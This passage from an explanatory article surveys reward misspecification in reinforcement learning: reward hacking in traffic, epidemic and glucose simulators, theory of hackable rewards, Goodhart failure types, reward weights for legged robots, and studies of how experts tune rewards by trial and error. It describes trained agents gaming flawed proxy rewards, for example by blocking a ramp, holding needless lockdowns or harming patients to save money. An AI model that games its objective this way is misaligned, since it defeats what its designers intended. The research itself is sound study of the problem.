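Pan and colleagues therefore proposed detecting the change from the policy's behaviour. A detector uses a trusted policy with acceptable performance to classify another policy as anomalous or not. Their simple detectors measured how differently the two policies choose actions. None was reliable, because each scored below 60% on at least one test, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%.

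### Later tests in the same simulators

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated three of these experiments. The proxy rewards used average speed for traffic, left out political cost for the epidemic, and used monetary cost for glucose. They compared each trained policy with a base policy, which is an ordinary way of doing the task. For traffic, the base policy was a common model of human driving. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where values closer to zero are better.

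| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the flawed reward | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulator, an agent rewarded for average speed produced a result 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an epidemic agent that kept a strict lockdown even when few people were infected. The glucose agent saved money in ways that harmed the patient's health.

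In the original glucose task, Pan and colleagues trained the agent on health risk and treated monetary cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two, training on cost and treating health risk as the true reward. The agent did badly both times, so neither quantity is a safe substitute for the other.

All the flawed rewards looked reasonable before training. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards are correlated in the situations that the base policies encounter. Human drivers who go faster get home sooner, and they hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Training led the agents into situations where the correlation no longer held. A designer who checks a reward against recordings of normal driving could therefore find that it agrees well with the true reward, and still end up with a policy that blocks the ramp.

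Their remedy, used for the third row of the table, penalizes visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. The theory suggests a penalty strength proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards, so a correlation of 0.8 calls for about twice the strength of a correlation of 0.95. The method did better than ordinary driving and good insulin control, but in the epidemic it remained far behind training on the true reward. The table also somewhat overstates its performance, because the penalty strength shown was chosen to give the most true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward would have little need for the flawed one.

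Penalizing unusual actions worked less well than penalizing unusual situations, and it brought no improvement over the base policy in the glucose or epidemic simulators. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step never takes an unusual action, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. This may also be why Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared actions, missed some of the bad policies.

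*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tests a related method in the traffic and epidemic simulators. The method trains for the worst case among the true rewards that correlate with the training reward. These papers mostly propose fixes, and no later work appears to have repeated the original sweep over network size, training time, action precision and noise. The evidence for abrupt thresholds in control tasks therefore still comes largely from the 2022 experiments.

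Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, try to get the weights right from the start. They test their method on lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway driving. Two language models first discuss the task and agree on a few measurable terms. The method then makes up pairs of outcomes, described only by the total of each term, and a person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair. If someone prefers an outcome with 10 fewer critical cases but 30 more days of lockdown, the weight on a case must be more than three times the weight on a day. Each answer rules out some weights, and the next pair is chosen so that its ranking depends on which of the remaining weights are used.

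The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two terms, to make the comparison easier. No policy has to be trained before the weights are chosen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ranked 500 simulated episodes by the learned reward and by the true reward. The two rankings agreed much better than when a language model wrote the whole reward from a description. However, the 500 episodes came from policies being trained on the true reward. A learned reward could rank them well and still give a high score to something like the blocked ramp, which such policies are unlikely to produce.

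### Why almost any wrong weight can mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a training reward is completely safe to optimize. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the first return and lowers the second. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement in one can ever make the other worse.

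A reward with two terms shows how a wrong weight produces such a pair. Suppose the true return is metres − 3·kJ and the designer trains on metres − 2·kJ. A change in gait that gains 2.5 metres for one extra kilojoule raises the training return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5. Any change that gains between 2 and 3 metres per extra kilojoule also raises the training return and lowers the true one. A training weight of 2.9 narrows this range to between 2.9 and 3 metres, and the range disappears only when the weights are equal.

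The theorem generalizes this to any environment with a finite number of states and actions, and to all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions partly at random. If two rewards are unhackable over all these policies, then either they rank the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. A training reward with different weights is therefore hackable unless the difference leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

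The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. Each term is the number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted, multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Because stochastic policies can be adjusted by tiny amounts, these counts can shift slightly in every direction the environment allows. If two rewards point in different directions in the space of these counts, some small shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

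Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Each set still contains policies that can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The exception is a finite set of policies. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but it receives a reward of 1 for each room. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, it has eight possible plans, and the wrong weights do no harm because any two rooms are worth more than any one room under both rewards. If the kitchen's true value is 3, however, the robot's reward ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although their true value is lower (2.5 against 3).

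Even with the original values, the robot's reward is no longer safe if policies can act randomly. For example, one policy might clean the kitchen nine times out of ten while another always cleans the attic. The first gets a reward of 0.9 and the second gets 1, but their true values are 1.8 and 1, so the worse policy gets the higher reward. Most robot policies choose actions partly at random during training, so the theorem's assumption about randomness is realistic.

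Skalse and colleagues claimed that, for any finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable pairing with another reward that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this also requires the policies' visit counts not to lie on a single line. Along a line, a return can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so two rewards that are not constant must rank the policies identically or in exactly the opposite order. The correction matters little in practice. The same paper extends the main result to simulators with imperfect physics, which can also rank two policies in the wrong order. For these simulators, there is no general guarantee even with a finite set of policies.

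The theorem doesn't show how much harm a wrong weight will do. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and even if no learner would ever encounter the pair. The definition therefore includes harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's reward can safely rank solving climate change too low, since the robot is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and four of Pan and colleagues' nine rewards support this.

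### How often the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often wrong weights do harm in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. They picked a true reward and a second reward at random and mixed them as

training reward = (1 − t)·(true reward) + t·(second reward)

They raised t in steps, moving weight from the true reward to the other one. For each mixture, they computed policies under increasing optimization pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal.

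In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The remaining 81% aren't all successes, since a training reward can also keep the true reward well below its maximum without making it fall. A decline was more likely the further the training reward was from the true one, so getting the weights roughly right helps.

Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners, and the best policy for any reward sits at a corner. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the training reward. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, both rewards rise at first. Once training reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which may lower the true reward. A weak learner may stop before that happens. A small change in the weights can also send training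 to a different corner and so produce completely different behaviour.

This suggests stopping optimization early. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a stopping point that provably avoids the decline. Stopping there avoided the decline in every experiment, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. To set the upper limit, a designer would have to know roughly how wrong the weights are.

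### Is a wrong weight its own kind of Goodhart failure?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people optimize it. In a regressional failure, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest values also selects for noise. In an extremal failure, optimization leads to unusual situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In a causal failure, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes the marks instead of teaching. In an adversarial failure, other people exploit the measure for their own aims.

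Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme doesn't include weights. They analyse a single measure and add in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics". Their closest category is a version of extremal failure in which a simplified measure is accurate enough until optimization moves away from the familiar region. This describes the traffic reward well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up, as happened with the blocked ramp.

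Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme covers measures that reflect only some of the factors a goal depends on. If the missing factor varies like ordinary noise, the failure is regressional; otherwise it is extremal. Leaving the political cost of lockdowns unpenalized seems to be an extremal failure, because the agent's own choices determine that cost.

The regressional model can also produce severe failures. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) again treats the measure as the goal plus an error. Optimizing the measure does little harm if the error follows a bell curve, but if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest-scoring options get worse as the measure rises. When a reward term has the wrong weight, the error in the return is the gap between the wrong weight and the right one, times the term's total. A small gap can therefore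 do great damage if the agent can make that total very large.

Calling a wrong weight an extremal failure is still slightly odd, because the weight is just as wrong in familiar situations as in strange ones. Mateusz's scheme in *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* fits better. It separates mistakes about which variables matter from mistakes about how the outcome depends on them, which it calls functional errors and which include extremal failure as a special case. A missing term would then be a structural error and a wrong weight would be a functional error, whether or not the agent reaches an extreme situation.

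*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, since a measure that was always imperfect and gets no worse hasn't collapsed. It also proposes separating rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards that have the right maximum but steer the learner away from it during training. The second kind can leave the learner at a local optimum. A single weight can cause either problem, as the energy weight did in the walking example.

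## Legged robots and the weight on energy and posture

Designers of legged robots usually have only a commanded speed and a rough idea of what a good gait looks like. They have no precise true reward like those in Pan and colleagues' simulators, so they add terms for energy, posture and smooth motion until the robot walks acceptably, and often end up with fifteen or twenty weights.

### A reward table for a walking robot

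Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, to keep walking and reaching when a motor fails. In the first stage of training, the robot only learns to walk, with a reward of 17 terms. The table below shows eight of them with their published weights. The values in the third column are invented but plausible for a slow walk.

| Term | Weight | Assumed value | Reward per step |
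|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | 1.0 | Perfect match | 1.0 |
| Height of the swinging feet | −30 | Two feet 3 cm too low | −0.054 |
| Foot placement | −10 | Four feet 5 cm off target | −0.1 |
| Tilt of the body | −5 | 0.1 radians (6°) off target | −0.05 |
| Vertical speed of the body | −0.02 | 0.1 m/s | −0.0002 |
| Joint torque | −0.0001 | 5 N·m in each of 12 joints | −0.03 |
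| Joint power | −0.00004 | 10 watts in each joint | −0.048 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | 100 rad/s² in each joint | −0.03 |

The first term rewards the task. The terms for feet and tilt specify how the robot should walk, and the last three discourage energy use and strain on the motors. Every penalty squares the error or quantity it measures.

The largest weight is 120 million times the smallest, yet the two penalties differ by less than a factor of two because the squared quantities differ so much in size. An error of 0.03 metres becomes 0.0009 when squared, while an acceleration of 100 rad/s² becomes 10,000. The weight on vertical speed is 80,000 times the weight on acceleration, but its penalty is 150 times smaller.

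These proportions hold only for this slow walk. If joint torque and speed both double, the torque penalty rises fourfold to 0.12 and the power penalty rises sixteenfold to 0.77. The power term therefore hardly matters at a gentle pace but cancels most of the velocity reward in a run. Even a large penalty may have no influence on the gait. If every gait needs the same torque to hold the body up, that part of the penalty lowers all their returns equally.

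The published table also gives a weight of +4 to two contact penalties, one for hard landings and one for feet that move while on the ground. Taken literally, these positive weights would reward the robot for stamping and sliding. The code that calculates the terms probably includes the minus sign.

Comparing weights between papers is even harder. *Shape Your Body* (2026) penalizes squared joint torque with a weight of 0.0004, and *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid, uses 0.6. Both average the penalty over the joints, but *SSR* first divides each torque by the motor's maximum. If that maximum is 100 N·m, its weight is equivalent to 0.00006 on squared raw torque, almost seven times smaller than the other paper's. *Shape Your Body* averages to keep the reward consistent across robots with different bodies, since a plain sum would penalize a robot with 24 joints about twice as much as one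 with 12.

Some differences are real, however. In the tables of Sabatini and colleagues, the weight on squared torque is −0.0002 for three small four-legged robots and −0.00000015 for the knees and ankles of the G1 humanoid. The humanoid's torques would have to be about 37 times larger for the same penalty. Its legs are stronger, but probably not by that much, so its reward does penalize torque less relative to the robot's strength.

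A term that rarely applies also needs a larger weight. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) give a weight of 1.0 to the time a foot spends in the air and between 0.02 and 0.2 to every other term. The air-time term applies only when a foot lands, and equals the seconds that foot spent in the air minus 0.4. If a foot lands every half second, after half a second in the air, the robot gains 0.1 every 25 control steps, or 0.004 per step. If a foot lands every tenth of a second, after a tenth of a second in the air, the robot loses 0.06 per step. The term adds little reward for a normal walk but discourages very quick steps.

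### Hopping, crawling and dragging legs

van Marum and colleagues trained a controller for Digit, a two-legged robot, and started with only three kinds of terms, for matching the commanded velocity, facing the right way and staying upright. The robot learned to jump along with both feet together. This followed the commands, and nothing in the reward favoured walking.

Five changes each led the robot to walk instead of hop. Four of them altered the reward, for example by adding a term for body height. The fifth changed only the amount of random exploration during training. Since the reward stayed the same in that case, walking must already have scored about as well as hopping, and which gait the robot learned depended on the exploration.

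The robot received a reward whenever only one foot had been on the ground at some point in the last 0.2 seconds, a term that needed no tuning. When the command was to stand, this reward was constant, because rewarding the robot for keeping both feet on the ground would have penalized the steps it needs to recover from a push.

These terms were enough for walking in simulation, but the gait lacked some qualities the real robot needs. Van Marum and colleagues added terms for foot position, arm position, smooth motion and torque. They say they don't know whether the simpler reward was inadequate or the algorithm had failed to optimize it fully. They suspect a local optimum for the air-time term, since the policies tended to settle on steps that were too quick.

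Van Marum and colleagues fixed one fault without changing the reward. When they pushed the real robot sideways, it sometimes fell under the first controller after a weaker push but withstood a stronger one. They trained a new controller with the same reward and longer, more varied pushes, and it passed every test. With the learned controllers, the robot also stamped its feet and used at least 33 joules per metre more than with the manufacturer's controller. To address this, they propose changing the reward to put more emphasis on low contact forces.

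A reward without energy or style terms can produce a gait that would damage a robot. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with only a reward for matching the commanded velocity. It moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, which the team considered too violent to try on the real robot.

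An energy penalty discourages such movements, but too heavy a penalty also discourages the task. How heavy is too heavy can depend on the task, even for the same robot. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated dog to run with several weights on the total torque of its motors. Weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task returns, but at 0.1 the dog crawled. That weight worked well when the same dog was trained to walk, and a humanoid learning to sit down did equally well with 0.01 and 0.1.

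The dog trained with a weight of 0.01 learned to run, while the one trained with a weight of 0.1 learned to crawl. Scoring the running dog with the 0.1 weight would show whether that reward favors crawling over running or whether training got stuck in a local optimum.

While preparing a real Go2, Peri and colleagues saw stranger ways of saving torque. One policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two. Another raised its body as high as it could, because straighter legs need less torque to hold it up. That left the joints little room to move, so the robot kept up its speed with short, rapid steps. In simulation, one of their comparison methods cut energy use so much that a humanoid fell over, barely using its motors, and earned almost no task reward.

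The effect of the energy weight can also be abrupt. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated Unitree Go1 to run as fast as possible. It reached 2.12 metres per second without an energy term, but only 1.55 with an energy weight of 0.0001. Raising the weight a hundredfold, to 0.01, lowered the speed only to 1.45, and some weights in between gave slightly higher speeds than 0.0001 did. A designer who tried only weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 might conclude that the energy term hardly affects speed.

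On rough ground, the energy penalty improved the robot's walking. Without it, the standard algorithm performed poorly even when Mahankali and colleagues scored the robot only on following commands. They suggest the penalty may help the robot explore or learn which actions matter. If so, it acts as a shaping term as well as discouraging energy use, and the best weight for learning may differ from the one that reflects how much saving energy matters.

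### Raising the penalties gradually

Knox and colleagues suggested raising a car's crash penalty gradually so that an untrained car would still drive. The same idea applies to the many small penalties on a legged robot. Suppose an untrained robot gets 0.2 per step for its speed and loses 0.5 in penalties, while standing still scores 0. Moving gives it a total of −0.3, so it learns to stand. If the penalties start at a tenth of their final size, moving gives it 0.15, which is better than standing. Once the robot gets 0.9 for its speed and its smoother gait loses only 0.3 under the full penalties, it can keep walking with a total of 0.6.

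In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with penalties multiplied by a factor that started small and rose toward 1 during training. They reported that the robot tended to end up standing still if the full penalties applied from the beginning. The reward in *Shape Your Body* also includes a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1.

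Zhong and colleagues train their robot in two stages, with different reward weights in each. The robot first learns to walk with its arm fixed. After about 10,000 rounds of training, the arm starts to move and the reward gains terms for reaching. The weight on matching the commanded velocity falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the penalty for the wrong body posture doubles, because the robot now has to lean to help the arm reach.

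Raising the penalties on a schedule can get the robot past a local optimum, but it doesn't change which behavior scores highest under the final weights. If standing still scores higher than even a good walk at full penalties, a robot that has learned to walk may stop again as the penalties rise. The designer still has to choose the final weights, and also how fast to approach them.

### A gait that no weights can select

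In the earlier walking example, no energy weight could select the jog. A gait can also be out of reach when the designer is free to set every weight. Suppose a robot can learn three gaits, with these scores for speed and economy:

| Gait | Speed | Economy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10v |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4v + 4e |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10e |

Here v is the weight on speed and e is the weight on economy. A's and C's totals average 5v + 5e, so the better of the two scores at least that much. B scores 4v + 4e, which is less unless both weights are zero, in which case all three gaits tie. So no non-negative weights make B score higher than both A and C.

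On a graph of speed against economy, gait B lies below the straight line from A to C, so any weighted sum of speed and economy with positive weights scores A or C above B. B is still a sensible choice, since it is more economical than A and faster than C.

Alternating between A and C is worse than using B when every trip has to meet a minimum for both speed and economy. Suppose a robot needs at least 3 for each to deliver something before its battery runs out. With B, it succeeds every time. With A, it runs out of power on the way, and with C, it never leaves. A robot that splits its trips equally between A and C therefore fails on every trip, even though its averages of 5 for speed and 5 for economy are both higher than B's scores.

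Switching gaits within a trip could work if only the trip's averages mattered and switching took no extra time or energy. It would not suit a robot that has to walk beside a person or carry a full tray, because the robot would alternate between sprinting and stopping. Sprinting may also overheat the motors, no matter how long the robot rests afterwards.

Requiring an average economy of at least 4 doesn't fix this either. A robot that uses A on 60% of its trips and C on 40% meets the requirement with an average speed of 6, which is faster than B. The requirement has to apply to each trip. For example, the designer could reward speed and subtract 7 for any trip with an economy below 4. A then scores 3, B scores 4 and C scores 0. This reward is still a weighted sum, but one term now measures whether a trip's economy is below 4 instead of how high it is.

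### Adjusting the weights during training

Several methods reduce the amount of tuning by letting the training process set some of the weights. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adjust them according to how close the robot is to a limit. Their method, ROGER, was designed for robots that learn in the real world, where a fall during training can break the machine. For a four-legged robot that should walk forward without tilting, it calculates

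Δ = (roll ÷ limit)² + (pitch ÷ limit)², up to a maximum of 1

from the sideways and forward tilt in recent episodes. The weight on speed is 1 − Δ, and the penalties share the remaining Δ. A robot that rolls to half its limit and doesn't pitch has a weight of 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on roll. At the limit, speed counts for nothing and the robot learns only to tilt less. The weights also change within each stride, so the reward is no longer a sum with fixed weights.

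In simulation, a 60 kg Unitree B1 trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres per second, the same as when it was rewarded for speed alone, and exceeded a tilt limit once in 50,000 steps. With the best fixed penalty, the robot also stayed within its limits almost all the time but reached only about 0.3 metres per second. A real B1 then learned to walk in just under an hour and didn't fall in any of five trials.

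The designer still chooses which quantities to limit and where to set the limits. A maximum tilt in degrees is much easier to choose than a penalty per degree, but a limit that is too strict slows learning. The method's guarantees also assume that small changes have only small effects on the robot's behavior. This isn't true of a simulated one-legged hopper, which could still fall, although it hopped 20% further and used 57% less torque than with the default reward.

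Other methods save energy only where this doesn't interfere with the task. Mahankali and colleagues apply one called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible. Like HEPO, which helped with the students' cabinet-opening rewards, EIPO raises the weight on the task whenever the main policy falls behind a reference policy. However, EIPO's reference policy learns from the task reward alone.

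The simulated Go1 reached 2.86 metres per second with EIPO and 2.12 with a policy trained on speed alone. The speed-only policy had no energy penalty, so it almost certainly stopped at a local optimum. Mahankali and colleagues think EIPO may do better because it keeps changing the energy weight during training. On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating, while a policy trained with a fixed energy weight of 0.01 peaked at about 1.5.

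EIPO still needs a starting weight, which Mahankali and colleagues set to 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground. The task reward is also written by hand, with its own weights on turning and sideways motion. Giving the task strict priority is another design choice. Among the three gaits above, EIPO would always pick A, because it never gives up speed to save energy.

Peri and colleagues follow the same priority with a single policy. At each update, their method finds the small policy changes that would most improve the task and most reduce energy use. It then removes any part of the energy change that points along or against the task change, so saving energy has almost no immediate effect on the task. It also keeps the energy change no larger than the task change. In simulation, this cut energy use by an average of 64% compared with training without an energy penalty, at about the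 same task performance. A real Go2 drew about 20% less current when walking than it did with a hand-tuned torque penalty, and about the same when standing.

On four of six tasks, the method found better combinations of performance and energy than any of the fixed weights Peri and colleagues tried. If those combinations lie beyond the straight lines between the fixed-weight results, the geometric limit can't explain the difference, because some fixed weight would have ranked the better policy higher. In that case, training either didn't use that weight or got stuck. The designer still has to choose the energy formula and all the style terms. The dragging legs and the short, rapid steps appeared when Peri and colleagues rewarded energy saving with ordinary style terms or without any, and for the real robot they switched to imitating recorded movements.

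### Searching for weights in an outer loop

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) search for the weights automatically in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*. The designer supplies the reward terms and a test of success, such as staying up, following the commanded speed and not moving too jerkily. Like Gupta and colleagues' method, this one adjusts the weights in an outer loop. It does so to make the trained policy pass the test more often.

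Small adjustments to the weights are often not enough to find a good combination. Xie and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with about 100 random combinations of three weights and plotted each policy's performance. The plot had many separate peaks, so an outer loop that adjusts the weights and accepts only improvements can stop at a low peak. A designer who changes one weight at a time presumably has the same problem.

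Their method, MORSE, therefore jumps to new weights when progress stalls, and is more likely to jump while the success rate is low. It favors weights unlike those it has already tried, and it restarts the policy after a jump so that behavior learned under the old weights doesn't carry over. In eight simulated tasks, MORSE did about as well as weights tuned by experts, and better than an outer loop without jumps. One task used a Unitree A1 robot with nine reward terms. Its expert weights include −0.00000025 on joint acceleration, the same value as in Zhong and colleagues' table for a different robot. This suggests that designers often copy these numbers instead of tuning them.

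The tests were easier than a new task would be, because Xie and colleagues set the limits on jerky movement by first training a policy with the experts' weights and measuring how it moved. On a new robot, the designer would have to choose these limits without such a policy to measure. The designer still has to write the reward terms and choose the range in which to search for each weight. Xie and colleagues warn that the search remains hard with very many terms, and recommend narrowing the ranges in advance.

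### Replacing the terms

Recorded movements can replace most of the style terms. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They fitted the movements to a Unitree A1 and, as in the imitation learning described earlier, used a classifier to reward the robot for moving like the dog. This style reward lies between 0 and 1.

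A style reward learned from motion recordings replaced 13 hand-written style terms. The robot followed speed commands, used less energy per distance travelled than it did with those terms, and changed its gait as it sped up, much as a dog does. The designer still has to weight style against the task, here at 0.65 and 0.35, but setting one ratio between two bounded rewards is much easier than balancing 13 terms in different units. The designer also has to find suitable recordings, which is harder for a robot that doesn't resemble any animal.

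Tachyon 3 is a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught it to stand up using only requirements, with no reward function. For example, each joint has to end within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target, and the probability of a fall has to be zero. Each requirement has a weight that starts at zero, increases while the robot violates the requirement and decreases once the robot meets it.

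Ishihara and colleagues compared training on requirements with five hand-written rewards for the final pose and for not falling. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the two kinds of requirement that matched those rewards. The robot got upright with the requirements but not with any of the five rewards. The best of the five rewarded the robot for each improvement in its pose, much like potential-based shaping. The researchers don't claim that no reward could work, and five attempts are few for reward tuning. On the real robot, a policy trained with additional safety requirements stood up from all 19 starting poses.

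A missing requirement causes the same trouble as a missing term. When the requirements covered only the pose, falls and contact between the body and the floor, the robot swung its legs at up to 8.9 radians per second. Adding a limit of 2 radians per second brought the peak down to 1.1. The pose became slightly less accurate, so the requirements still conflict when the robot can't meet all of them perfectly.

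The designer has to choose every limit, and the method doesn't work with every learning algorithm. Two of the four that Ishihara and colleagues tried failed to learn the task. The method also doesn't suit goals without a natural limit, such as walking as fast as possible. For those, they suggest combining the requirements with a reward.

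## Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

Most tables of reward weights come from trial and error. The designer trains a policy, watches it, changes the reward and trains again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at companies and universities, half of whom had last worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. All the driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

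Thirteen of the 24 experts had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because the agent exploited a loophole in it. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Only two had used the reward to score example episodes, which would show whether it ranks good behaviour above bad.

A reward that someone keeps changing until learning succeeds may become tailored to one learning algorithm and still describe the task incorrectly. Booth and colleagues looked for both problems in a task small enough that they could calculate the best policy exactly.

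### The Hungry Thirsty grid world

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

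A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The reward function is a weighted sum in which each term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The task metric corresponds to the weights [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can add shaping by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat.

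### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped the combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, using different discount factors and learning rates (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). They then ranked the reward functions by the task metric summed over all of training, so a reward function scored well if agents learned the task quickly with it.

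Researchers compared four learning algorithms on 107 hand-written rewards. In the easiest layouts, the best policy under every reward was the intended one.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of items in the same order.

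| Rewards | What changed | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5,196 | Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 107 | Algorithm (six pairings) | −0.08 to 0.25 | 46% to 63% |

Suppose a designer tries two of these rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 and keeps the better one. If someone else then trains with a discount factor of 0.5, that reward is still the better of the two only about 52% of the time, barely above chance. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

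The results for the discount factor mix two effects, because changing it can change which policy has the highest return as well as how easily an agent learns from the reward. The tau of 0.11 is better evidence that the same reward can be easy for one learner and hard for another, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy has the highest return. Random variation between runs pulls these correlations toward zero, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher.

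With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while those trained with A2C averaged 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 new runs, the averages changed considerably, to about 139,000 and 15,000, but the gap was still large.

Rewards without shaping did surprisingly well. For two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric. The best of the 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric rescaled and shifted. In a retest, it matched or beat the rewards that had come first at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, but a shaped reward did better at the higher learning rate.

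Overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If researchers tune a reward on their own algorithm and then test a competing one with the same reward, the competitor may lose because of the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return doesn't, the shaping is leading the agent away from the task.

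### What thirty practitioners submitted

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could watch the task metric during training. Each received $40, and those with the ten best agents received another $10. The first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the remaining 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

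All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of participants added reward shaping. They tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions.

Booth and colleagues checked whether each submitted reward specified the task by calculating its best policy directly instead of training an agent, so any failure came from the reward rather than the learner. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout, although they were asked to write one that worked in all of them.

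The overfitting test covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

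However, the test counted a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes as overfitting, which is only four steps per 200-step episode. A participant also had three chances to fail, one for each algorithm. The 68% therefore includes some fairly mild cases, and the finding that 53% of the rewards specified the wrong task is more worrying.

### Why drinking forever wins

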